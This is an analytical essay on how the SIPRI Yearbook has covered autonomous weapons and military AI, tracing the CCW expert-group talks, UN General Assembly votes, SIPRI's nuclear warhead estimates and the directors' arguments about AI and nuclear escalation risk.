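# The SIPRI Yearbook and its coverage of military AI and autonomous weapons

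## What the SIPRI Yearbook is and how AI entered it

The SIPRI Yearbook is an annual reference work on armaments, disarmament and international security. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, or the Institute) has published it since 1969. Each edition covers the year before the one in its title, so Yearbook 2026 describes 2025. Most of its pages concern military spending, the arms trade, nuclear arsenals, armed conflicts and the treaties that limit weapons. Since 2014 the Yearbook has also covered diplomacy on autonomous weapons, and in 2024 artificial intelligence (AI) appeared in a chapter title for the first time.

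### The Institute and the first Yearbook

Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, proposed a peace research institute in 1964 to mark 150 years of unbroken Swedish peace. A royal commission under the diplomat Alva Myrdal worked out the plan, and the Swedish parliament established the Institute as an independent foundation on 1 July 1966. Its present director, Karim Haggag, recounts in *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption* (2026) that the founding mandate was to conduct "scientific research on questions of conflict and cooperation", with the practical purpose of understanding how states can settle conflicts peacefully. During the cold war, the Institute worked mainly on weapons of mass destruction, the arms trade and arms control. It later took up peace operations, climate change and food security.

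The Institute works from open sources such as official documents, published budgets and press reports. It has no inspectors and no access to classified files, so its authority depends on how carefully it compiles public information.

The first Yearbook came out on 12 November 1969. Its aim, which SIPRI (2019) repeated on the fiftieth anniversary, was to produce "a factual and balanced account of a controversial subject", namely the arms race and attempts to stop it. The Yearbook still covers both, and includes figures on weapons and money as well as accounts of negotiations. AI entered the Yearbook through its coverage of negotiations.

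Almqvist & Wiksell of Stockholm published that first edition, a 440-page volume titled *SIPRI Yearbook of World Armaments and Disarmament 1968/69*. According to SIPRI's *Previous editions*, a catalogue of the volumes up to 2015, Taylor & Francis took over the series in 1978 and Oxford University Press in 1986. The present subtitle, *Armaments, Disarmament and International Security*, dates from the 1995 edition, which at 920 pages is the longest in that catalogue. No volume is dated 1971, so the 2026 edition is the 57th rather than the 58th.

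### How an edition reaches its readers

Yearbook 2026 has three parts. The first, on international security and armed conflict, opens with Haggag's introduction and then covers the wars of 2025. The second covers military spending and armaments, with chapters on expenditure, arms production and the world's nuclear forces. The third covers non-proliferation, arms control and disarmament, and includes the AI chapter, which follows the one on conventional arms control. Annexes list arms control agreements, international security bodies and the key events of the year (SIPRI, 2026).

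SIPRI publishes much of the Yearbook's data before the book itself. Its *Annual Review 2025*, which covers the Institute's work month by month, lists military expenditure and arms transfers under April and the Yearbook under June. The spending figures are therefore no longer news by the launch, and the headline tends to come from the nuclear chapter. It did on 8 June 2026, when SIPRI's Swedish press release was titled *Allt större fokus på kärnvapen ger ökad risk för eskalering* (roughly, "Ever greater focus on nuclear weapons raises the risk of escalation").

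A printed copy of the Yearbook costs £100. SIPRI (2026) offers a summary, the introduction and three sample chapters, on nuclear forces, AI and the governance of space security, for free. The rest of the edition is available only in print or by subscription to the online version, which has existed since 2010.

SIPRI made the editions from 1969 to 2016 free for the anniversary in 2019, and its free *Yearbook archives* now extend to Yearbook 2023. Volumes up to 2000 are single files, and later ones are split into chapters. On the same page, SIPRI warns that the editions are not comparable from one year to the next because it keeps revising its data and methods. This matters a good deal for the statistics but much less for the AI coverage, which is nearly all narrative.

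### The terms

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as one that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. A year earlier, under the same title, Palayer and Bruun (2025) used the shorter formula "select and engage". States have not agreed on a definition, and governments argue over the extra verb, "identify", because it affects which weapons a future agreement would cover.

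Diplomats usually speak of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) because their mandate uses that term. Boulanin preferred "autonomous weapon systems" (AWS) in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* (Yearbook 2023), arguing that lethality depends on how people use a weapon, not on its design. A system that destroys a radar station without injuring anyone can be just as autonomous as one that kills.

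Military AI is the wider category and covers every military use of AI, including software that sorts intelligence, plans logistics or suggests targets to a commander who then decides. Palayer and Bruun use the common name "decision support systems" for tools that help with targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. Bruun and colleagues use "AI" as a catch-all term for computing techniques that solve problems that once required human thought.

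Two legal terms recur. International humanitarian law governs the conduct of war and requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain, and take precautions when they attack. The 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW Convention) bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013, and a group of governmental experts (GGE) has led those talks since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single state can hold up a result.

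### From a section to a chapter

The Institute had published on AI and weapons long before the Geneva talks. Its 1987 book *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by A. M. Din, covered the uses of advanced computing in weapons and arms control, but was not part of the Yearbook.

Regular coverage in the Yearbook began with the 2014 edition, which included *The governance of autonomous weapons*, a nine-page text by Ian Anthony and Chris Holland. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, describes it as the Institute's first text on fully autonomous weapons. It appeared soon after states agreed, at the end of 2013, to make the subject a formal part of their work under the CCW Convention.

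The Institute then treated autonomous weapons as one more kind of conventional weapon that might need a rule. Those nine pages are part of a chapter by Anthony, Grip and Holland, *Conventional arms control and military confidence building*, which also covers landmines, cluster munitions, improvised explosive devices and military exercises in Europe. The chapter's summary mentions "artificial intelligence" once, in a remark about a shared ethical code for new technologies.

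For the years since, Bruun and colleagues refer readers to the editions of 2014 and 2017–25. The Institute's list omits Yearbook 2015, which covers the talks' first full year. In that edition, *Humanitarian arms control*, by Boulanin and Grip, spends about seven pages on the first meeting of experts on LAWS, held in Geneva in May 2014, before turning to cluster munitions.

Coverage then shrank to three pages in Yearbook 2017, by Ian Davis and co-authors, and four in Yearbook 2018, by Davis and Verbruggen. Davis, Verbruggen and Vincent Boulanin wrote a much longer section for the 2019 edition, with LAWS in its title. In the 2020 edition the subject had its own section, in a chapter by Davis, Peldán Carlsson and colleagues titled *Conventional arms control and new weapon technologies*. Laura Bruun wrote the 2021 and 2022 sections, and Boulanin wrote the 2023 section, the last to appear in a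 chapter on conventional arms control.

Yearbook 2024 was the first to name AI in a chapter title, *International governance of artificial intelligence, cyberspace and outer space*, by Boulanin, Pytlak and Raju. Boulanin wrote the section on AI, *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, which offers a possible reason for the change. He argued that for a decade diplomats and experts had looked at AI and security almost only in terms of autonomous weapons. In 2023 they began to treat AI as a concern in its own right. That year the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, and governments met at new summits on military AI and on the safety of advanced civilian systems.

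Boulanin was describing diplomacy there, but the Yearbook's table of contents changed in step with it. The Institute's own interests probably also played a part, since an institute with specialists in a field has the means and a motive to give that field a chapter. Haggag notes that over the past decade SIPRI added research programmes on emerging technologies, including AI and autonomous weapons.

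Yearbook 2025 then had a chapter on AI alone, chapter 12, by Jules Palayer and Bruun. Chapter 14 of Yearbook 2026 has the same title, with Boulanin as third author. The table shows the whole sequence.

| Yearbook | Subject in the title | Form | Pages | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Autonomous weapons | Section | 423–31 | 9 |
| 2015 | Humanitarian arms control | Part of a section | 589–95 | 7 |
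| 2017 | Humanitarian arms control regimes | Part of a section | 559–61 | 3 |
| 2018 | CCW Convention | Section | 383–86 | 4 |
| 2019 | CCW Convention and LAWS | Section | 449–61 | 13 |
| 2020 | GGE on LAWS | Section | 502–12 | 11 |
| 2021 | GGE on LAWS | Section | 518–24 | 7 |
| 2022 | AWS | Section | 532–44 | 13 |
| 2023 | AWS | Section | 463–70 | 8 |
| 2024 | AI, peace and security | Section | 525–39 | 15 |
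| 2025 | AI, peace and security | Chapter | from 329 | – |
| 2026 | AI, peace and security | Chapter | from 437 | – |

Attention to autonomous weapons has not grown steadily. The length of the coverage rose and fell until 2023, and the space added since then has gone to decision support and other military uses of AI, UN resolutions about military AI, and civilian AI that could help someone build a prohibited weapon or break into a computer network. Autonomous weapons take up roughly six of Boulanin's fifteen pages in Yearbook 2024, about five pages of Palayer and Bruun's coverage in 2025, and between six and seven pages in 2026. Bruun's section in Yearbook 2022 was about twice as long as any of these.

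The new arrangement is slightly less convenient for readers who follow the CCW Convention as a whole. They now need two chapters of Yearbook 2026, chapter 13 for weapons such as landmines and incendiary weapons and chapter 14 for autonomous weapons. But it places military and civilian AI together, which no edition before 2024 did.

SIPRI's choice of free sample chapters also shifted toward AI. For Yearbook 2024, SIPRI (2024) offered the chapters on nuclear forces and on international stability. A year later, SIPRI (2025) added the AI chapter, and the AI chapter in Yearbook 2026 is also free. Because the book costs £100, free access probably brings the AI chapters more readers than their place in the table of contents does.

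Few people have written these instalments, and Boulanin or Bruun has written or co-written every one since 2019. As a result, the coverage uses consistent terms and tracks who argued what over the years, but it also largely reflects the views of these two specialists and their co-authors.

The Yearbook's footnotes let readers check much of its account. For the GGE's 2023 meetings, Boulanin often cites the UN's video recordings, giving the hour and minute when a delegation spoke. The other main sources are states' working papers and the conference reports of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Occasionally a source is not public. One judgement in Yearbook 2023, about disillusion among diplomats, rests partly on Boulanin's interview with an unnamed Chilean diplomat.

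Editions do not keep strictly to the previous year either. In Yearbook 2026, Bruun and colleagues mention that a summit on military AI due in September 2025 was postponed to February 2026, and that the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI early in 2026. But because the book appears in June, it gives only the date of the CCW Convention's November 2026 review conference, which was to decide what became of the GGE.

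## What the Yearbook records of the talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

In the AI chapter of Yearbook 2026, Bruun and colleagues mainly record which diplomatic bodies met in 2025, what drafts they discussed and which governments objected to which wording.

### The mandate and the rolling text

In November 2023 the parties to the CCW gave the GGE until the end of 2026 to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This committed governments to very little, because elements are less than a draft treaty and "without prejudging its nature" left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

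The group met for ten days a year under Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador. In 2024 he introduced the rolling text, a draft he revised as delegations worked through it. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts. Part one characterizes LAWS. Part two affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them in full and places its duties on states and people, not on machines. Part three contains bans and limits on use. Part four lists supporting measures such as legal reviews, testing, training and safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Part five covers responsibility, including investigations when something goes wrong.

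The bans and limits follow the two-tier approach. The first tier bans weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for instance because they are inherently indiscriminate or because their users cannot anticipate and limit the effects. Under the second tier, which covers all other LAWS, states would limit the types of target, the length and area of an operation and the number of attacks. They would also make sure they can deactivate the weapon in time and that it cannot significantly change its mission without a person stepping in.

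Bruun and colleagues report growing support for this structure, though states still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier. Part of its appeal may be that the ban adds little to existing law, since a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is already unlawful. In a working paper for the group's last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) went further, recommending a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and a rule limiting all others to targets that are military by nature.

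By September 2025, some governments thought the draft was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. Brazil read out a joint statement for 42 parties, including France, Germany and Pakistan, and Reaching Critical Will (2025) counted the statement among the session's highlights. The 42 parties, only about a third of the Convention's 128, did not say whether the instrument should be legally binding. Other governments replied that existing law was enough and that the group should keep clarifying how it applies.

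### Three disputes over wording

China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", which is in the GGE's mandate and title. Most other states wanted to drop it. Like Boulanin in Yearbook 2023, they argued that lethality depends on use, and they warned that the word could leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. The December 2025 text includes the ICRC's suggestion to keep the word but specify that a system is not excluded from the characterization just because it can be used without killing. Israel and the United States initially supported the idea.

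States also disagreed over whether the text should include the verb "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted it to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. They argued that identification comes before selection and is central to telling soldiers from civilians, and that a text without it might cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom answered that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb could narrow the talks too far. The December text and the Yearbook chapter both have all three verbs, but the summary of the chapter by Bruun and colleagues on the Institute's website has only "select and engage".

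Suppose a drone carries an explosive charge and homes in on radar signals. On one mission, its crew sends it to circle over a district for two hours and attack any radar whose signal matches its stored library. Both formulas cover the drone because it identifies, selects and attacks targets itself. On another mission, the crew has already located three radars belonging to one air-defence battery, and the drone only chooses which of them to hit. "Select and engage" still covers it, but a government could argue that the longer formula does not, because the crew identified the targets. If the radars are unattended, a strict reading of "lethal" might exclude both missions.

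The third dispute was about human control. In den Bosch proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise between states that demand "meaningful human control" and states that think the right degree of human involvement depends on the situation. Most delegations liked the phrase but disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that humanitarian law already implicitly requires such control. The United States held that control and judgment help a state comply with the law but are not legal requirements in themselves. India and Israel also asked whether the phrase would apply to design and deployment as well as use.

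In Austria's view, sending the drone out for two hours with no human control over what it attacks could be unlawful in itself. In the American view, the commander would break the law only if the attack failed the usual tests of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Either side could accept the wording of the December text, that control and judgement "is needed to ensure" compliance.

Bruun and colleagues conclude that the arguments over definitions come from states' "vested interests" in a broad or narrow agreement. This is plausible, but they cite no source for it and name no weapons programme that a government was trying to protect. The chapter documents the states' positions better, though for several of them it relies on meeting reports by Reaching Critical Will. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* explains, in a note on Varella (2026), that Reaching Critical Will is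 the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which wants strong rules on these weapons. Its reports are therefore not neutral, though they are detailed.

### Votes and reports in New York

The UN General Assembly, which unlike the GGE decides by vote, held two days of consultations on LAWS in May 2025, the first mandated meeting on the subject at UN headquarters. The 96 states that took part discussed matters that the GGE mostly leaves aside, such as police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups. Most still preferred to keep the main talks in Geneva.

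The Assembly adopted two resolutions on 1 December 2025.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAWS | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| Military AI | 167 | 5: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 5: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |

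The LAWS resolution urged the parties to the CCW Convention to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", but it arranged no new meetings. Poland and Türkiye abstained but co-sponsored the resolution on military AI, so their hesitation was probably about the direction of the LAWS talks rather than AI in general.

The United States had voted for the LAWS resolution in 2024, and Israel had abstained. Bruun and colleagues think the change of US administration, geopolitical tension and objections to the text likely explain the shift, but they cite no explanation from either government. In the US case, other evidence in the chapter supports the first reason. The United States also voted against the military AI resolution and rejected a new UN forum on civilian AI, which suggests a broader distaste for UN work on AI.

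The military AI resolution followed a June 2025 report by the secretary-general, António Guterres. The Assembly had asked him to collect states' views on military AI other than LAWS. Governments hoped for faster and more precise operations, better intelligence and fewer errors. They feared loss of human control, less time for targeting decisions, a widening gap between rich and poor armed forces, and unintended escalation. Guterres recommended a dedicated UN process open to all states and, in passing, urged nuclear-armed states to leave any decision on nuclear use to humans.

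The Assembly took the smaller step of scheduling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. Presenting the proposal, the Dutch delegate said that its sponsors did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. Bruun and colleagues interpret the choice of Geneva as a wish to use the expertise developed there over ten years of talks on autonomous weapons.

The authors also use the same report to suggest that states are better able to deal with autonomous weapons than with military AI, or at least have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, but this inference needs more care. In 2024, 73 states sent the secretary-general their views on LAWS, while in 2025 he received only 31 submissions from states on military AI.

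Part of the gap comes from how submissions were counted. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the LAWS exercise drew 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, so some countries must have written jointly. The fair comparison is between 58 documents on LAWS and 31 on military AI. Submissions from outside government also fell, from 33 to 18. Both groups sent a little over half as many documents as before, which suggests a shared cause. Military AI was a newer and vaguer subject, and few organizations had spent a decade urging people to write about it. The timetable was also about four weeks shorter, and it overlapped with a GGE session and the New York consultations.

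This explanation may well be right, since diplomats can reuse material from ten years of Geneva statements. But the numbers show only that fewer governments made submissions. Comparing the submissions of states that responded both times would be a better test.

The main forum outside the UN was REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. The third summit was postponed, but South Korea kept attention on the process by using a UN Security Council debate in September to launch *Responsible by Design*, the report of REAIM's expert commission. Some states told the secretary-general that such initiatives are useful but could fragment discussion of the subject and weaken more inclusive talks.

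### Civilian AI and the missing battlefield

The other half of the chapter is about civilian AI. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and restricted both to non-military uses. The organizers of the Paris summit in February 2025 shifted the focus from catastrophic risks to access, jobs and sustainability. The declaration was signed by 62 states, but not by the United Kingdom or the United States. The EU issued a voluntary code to help developers comply with its AI Act, China proposed a world AI cooperation organization, and the Trump administration set out to remove regulation and secure American dominance. The UN discusses military and civilian AI separately, although the same model can serve both purposes. The EU has begun to make that division less clear by including defence among the 11 sectors in its plan for wider use of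 AI.

Yearbook 2026 reports later developments in many of the subjects covered by Palayer and Bruun's chapter in Yearbook 2025. The 2025 edition reported the adoption of the EU's AI Act and of the UN compact that called for a scientific panel. The 2026 edition reports the code of practice and the panel's terms of reference. According to the 2026 edition, most discussions of military AI outside the debate on autonomous weapons were still exploratory in 2025.

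In the introduction to Yearbook 2026, Haggag refers readers to the AI chapter for a survey of military applications, but the chapter contains no such survey, no list of weapons in service and no account of an attack. In the online summary, Bruun and colleagues mention that reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine drew policymakers' attention to decision support systems, but they discuss neither war in the chapter. Their evidence therefore cannot show how common autonomous weapons are, how well they work or whether any government changed its practice because of the talks.

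### What happened in 2026

Bruun and colleagues predicted that 2026 would be "a defining year" for the debate on LAWS, but doubted whether the GGE would agree on a text. The GGE agreed on one on 4 September 2026, after a final session in which delegations were still arguing over the opening paragraph.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records that South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" to the characterization. Ireland, New Zealand and Panama resisted or urged caution. The delegations also debated an exception for weapons aimed at a "specific group of targets", a case almost exactly like the drone choosing among three known radars. Ireland objected that the crew's original judgement becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", to make clear that a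 person had chosen each one.

On the last day, in den Bosch read out his understanding of the compromise, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the exception applies when the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined the group themselves, for example a particular formation, but not when they give the weapon a category and let it find the members. He added that the characterization depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its intended purpose. That makes it hard to classify a drone that can carry out both kinds of attack, and lawyers will probably argue about it.

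States made concessions to reach agreement. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the restrictions and the affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But it said Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, which no longer included the December 2025 version's references to design and development, ethical considerations, and international law beyond humanitarian law. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record that the language on control created no new legal standard, so the agreed text did not resolve the old dispute.

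A week later, governments drew conflicting conclusions from the report. At the preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a place for discussion. The United States praised the result and asked for several more years of technical work.

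Support for negotiations was meanwhile growing quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties in favour in August, and Human Rights Watch counted 70 in September, more than half of the Convention's members. A majority was not enough under the consensus rule. At the November review conference, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed opening negotiations, but the proposal failed. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations.

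The forecast was half right. It correctly identified the two events that would matter most to the debate, and the GGE did better than predicted. But the conference put off the main decision, so 2026 settled less than the forecast had suggested.

Large majorities at the UN General Assembly in New York continued to support resolutions on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the vote in the First Committee, where states vote on disarmament drafts before the full Assembly does. A year later the campaign reported 163 votes in favour, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Bruun and colleagues had pointed out that states could move the talks to the Assembly, or leave the UN altogether as they did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. The obstacle is that even some supporters of a treaty oppose leaving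 the Convention. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September and, in the same speech, warned against taking the subject elsewhere.

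## What the Yearbook counts, and what it argues about AI and nuclear weapons

The Yearbook is best known for its numbers, especially its annual estimate of the world's nuclear warheads. Its coverage of AI and nuclear weapons consists mostly of arguments, chiefly in the directors' introductions to the 2025 and 2026 editions.

### Estimating a warhead stockpile

No government lets outsiders count its warheads, so researchers estimate the number from other evidence. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, use a country's missiles, submarines and bombers, which appear in satellite images, parades and budget papers. They also use the plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably produced, which roughly limits how many warheads it could have built. They estimate that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has material for at least 90.

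Some entries depend on a chain of inference. The world table lists 12 deployed Indian warheads, up from none, because Kristensen and Korda now think India may have put a few warheads to sea. They infer this because India has begun placing missiles in sealed canisters and sending a submarine on occasional patrols. Analysts had long assumed that India stored its warheads apart from its launchers.

Researchers can check their estimates against official statements. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is closer. Such checks are becoming scarcer. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, ending the declarations that researchers had used. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021.

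The Federation of American Scientists also publishes a well-known count, but Kristensen and Korda produce both, so agreement between the two confirms nothing.

Between January 2025 and January 2026 the world total fell, although the number of usable warheads rose. SIPRI (2026) set the two years side by side:

| Warheads | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 3,912 | 4,012 | +100 |
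| In storage | 5,702 | 5,733 | +31 |
| Military stockpile (deployed and stored) | 9,614 | 9,745 | +131 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 2,627 | 2,442 | −185 |
| Total inventory | 12,241 | 12,187 | −54 |

The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The number of retired warheads fell by 185 while the usable stockpile grew by 131, so the world total fell by 54. Moving a warhead from a depot to a missile raises the deployed figure without changing the total, so a government can have more weapons ready for use in a year when it owns fewer of them.

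Part of the change reflects better information. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 additional stockpiled warheads and 78 of the 100 additional deployed ones, and Kristensen and Korda attribute the Russian rise partly to a reassessment. China, India and North Korea account for the other 40 stockpiled warheads. The 2026 table also lists 80 retired French submarine warheads where the 2025 table had none, though France's stockpile stayed at 290. Without these 80, the world total would have fallen by 134.

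A figure like 12,187 is less exact than it looks, because it adds up national estimates that are mostly rounded. The American and SIPRI figures for Russia alone differ by almost four times the year's change in the world total.

Kristensen and Korda expect the total to start rising soon because dismantlement is slowing. The table alone does not show this slowdown. SIPRI's earlier figures, reprinted in PIR Center's *Additional Infographics for Chapter 2*, imply that the American and Russian stock of retired warheads fell by 193 during 2024. It fell by more in 2025, by 265. Newly retired warheads and revised estimates also affect these figures, so the forecast may still be right.

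SIPRI warns against comparing figures from different editions of the Yearbook. Yearbook 2024 gave a world total of 12,121 warheads for January 2024, which SIPRI later raised to 12,405 by adding retired warheads. Comparing the 2024 and 2025 editions therefore suggests a rise of 120 warheads, while the revised figures show a fall of 164. Yearbook 2025 can be safely compared with Yearbook 2026 because the new table repeats the January 2025 totals unchanged.

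Reporters sometimes confuse the total with the stockpile. Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026) reported that global inventories were "once again increasing". AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* correctly reported a marginal decrease and quoted Haggag as saying that the dangers were still rising.

### Why nobody has a count of autonomous weapons

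SIPRI's other main data sets measure money and large weapons. In the Yearbook 2026 summary, SIPRI puts the revenues of the 100 largest arms companies at $679 billion in 2024 and identifies 66 exporters and 162 importers of major arms. The summary of the chapter on missiles and drones describes how armed forces used them in 2025 and reports a shift towards "autonomous, AI-integrated platforms". None of these three summaries gives a number for autonomous weapons or for military AI.

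The same booklet's summary of the chapter on armed conflict lists autonomous weapon systems and AI-assisted targeting among the technologies "now being routinely used" in war. A year earlier, Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) called lethal fully autonomous weapons "a relatively remote possibility". Practice may have changed in a year, but it seems more likely that the two statements refer to different weapons. Both can be defensible because there is no agreed definition of autonomous weapons.

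The closest thing to a count is in the introduction to Yearbook 2026, where Haggag writes that over 90 countries and more than 65 non-state groups operate drones. Haggag cites a 2024 brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies and a 2026 text from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, rather than SIPRI data. The figures cover uncrewed vehicles of any kind, so a militia that flies a small camera drone by hand is counted the same way as an army with drones that choose their own targets.

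Even with a definition, counting would be hard. Targeting software, unlike a missile silo, can't be photographed by satellite. Two drones from the same production line may look identical even though only one can select a target on its own, and a software update can remove that difference overnight. Haggag notes that many armed forces are fitting modern software and sensors to old equipment, some of it more than 50 years old. The scarcity of fissile material limits how many warheads a country can build, but software has no similar limit, since an army with one copy of a program can make thousands. Researchers could list the weapons whose makers advertise autonomous targeting, but the list would reflect marketing as well as capability.

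### Smith's argument about a new arms race

The difficulty of counting software is also central to the argument about nuclear weapons that Dan Smith, then the Institute's director, made in Yearbook 2025. *International stability, human security and the nuclear challenge* (Smith, 2025) begins with competition in cyberspace, outer space and the oceans. Smith argues that this race will be more about quality than quantity, so governments will find it harder to tell who is ahead, and "the old largely numerical formulas of arms control will no longer suffice". He then describes how new technology might expose nuclear forces, before turning to AI. He writes that AI has benefits, but that careless adoption could add to nuclear risk, because faster decisions in a crisis could lead to war through misunderstanding or a technical accident.

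The claim about speed has the clearest mechanism. In a June 2025 study of AI and nuclear risk, SIPRI (2025) explained that decision support and automation may push leaders to react faster, which raises the chance of miscalculation. But faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If a government has fifteen minutes between a first alarm and its last chance to respond, software that cuts the analysis from six minutes to one gives the leader five more minutes to decide. The danger arises if commanders start expecting an answer within five minutes because the software can produce one. The risk therefore depends largely on procedures, which a government can change.

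There is also little public evidence that AI plays such a role today. Kristensen and Korda report that it contributes to many nuclear command systems, but they assume that it mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring, so they do not cover it in detail. This remains an assumption because the systems are highly secret. Smith's warning is best read as being about what governments might adopt next.

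Smith's main example is from September 1983, when Soviet early-warning software reported five missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not fully trust the software and thought it illogical to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Smith asks whether a future Petrov would have time to decide. But the software was wrong, and a better system might have raised no alarm. For AI to make things worse, it would have to fail in a real crisis, and officers would have to trust it more than Petrov trusted his software. Such a failure is at least plausible because, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out, there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war.

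Smith's claim that technology may leave nuclear forces vulnerable is more speculative, and it mostly concerns technologies other than AI. He says quantum sensors might one day find submarines, which governments have treated as almost invulnerable, and missile defences might stop a retaliatory strike. He cites a magazine article for the submarine claim, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested missile defences against a real long-range attack.

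He also writes that starting a nuclear war would be self-destructive even for a side with better defences and sensors. If so, exposure gives nobody a good reason to attack, but it could still make war more likely if a government fears that its opponent sees things differently. Kristensen and Korda describe the same fear about missiles with several warheads. One of these missiles can destroy weapons in up to ten silos, so leaders in a crisis may feel pressure to fire first. Submarines that an enemy could find would add to that pressure, and shorter decision times would make it more dangerous.

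It seems right that governments will struggle to tell who is ahead. Someone who knows that China has about 620 warheads still can't tell from that how good its warning software is. A government unsure of its lead might hesitate to attack. But Haggag expects uncertainty to have the opposite effect, at least in arms planning, with planners leaning towards worst-case assumptions as information about arsenals becomes scarcer.

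The conclusion about arms control depends on what "suffice" means. A cap on warheads cannot limit software that nobody can count, so a treaty that set only numerical limits would miss part of the problem, though it would still limit the damage a war could do. Smith still wants the three largest powers to make further cuts, along with smaller steps such as hotlines and promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and he thinks new technology could help inspectors monitor agreements. The end of New START also showed that a numerical treaty can provide information as well as limits, since the two sides and SIPRI had learned from its data exchanges what each side had deployed.

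### Haggag and the conventional route to nuclear war

In the introduction to Yearbook 2026, Haggag focuses on danger arising on the battlefield rather than in the warning centre. He argues that drones, precise long-range missiles and AI for targeting and battle management blur the line between conventional and nuclear conflict, because a country can now threaten its enemy's nuclear forces without using a nuclear weapon.

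Recent events support Haggag's case. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine used more than 100 drones smuggled into Russia to attack airbases that housed nuclear-capable bombers. A month earlier, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. Kristensen and Korda add that five countries field missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a government under attack may not know which kind is coming.

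Neither episode led to nuclear use. Russia dispersed its bombers, and India and Pakistan both took steps to keep their fighting conventional. The two cases show that conventional attacks now reach nuclear forces, but not how likely escalation is. AI plays a minor part in Haggag's examples, since cheap drones and accurate missiles could produce most of the effect he describes without it.

The damage from Spider's Web is uncertain. SIPRI says the attack reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, but Kristensen and Korda's count of strategic bombers drops only from about 67 to 60. SIPRI's figure may include repairable aircraft, or shorter-range bombers that Kristensen and Korda list separately.

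### A quotation that is not in the Yearbook

Many people learned of Smith's argument through news reports that attributed a more dramatic sentence to him: if governments ever fully handed the launch decision to AI, "we'd be approaching true doomsday scenarios". In *AI and Nuclear Weapons?*, an article for the Indian outlet NewsX, Mukherjee (2025) gave the Yearbook's introduction as the source of the sentence and presented the idea as the edition's main warning. NDTV's *AI for nuclear launch decision is true doomsday scenario* also gave the introduction as the source.

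The sentence does not appear there or in SIPRI's press release, *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025). Smith may well have said it to a reporter, since he told DW something similar in *Risk of nuclear war grows amid new arms race* (2025), that the decision to launch "cannot be made by artificial intelligence". But a remark to a journalist is different from a finding in a reference book, and this one concerns a different danger from the one in the introduction, where Smith worries about people who still make the decision but have too little time.

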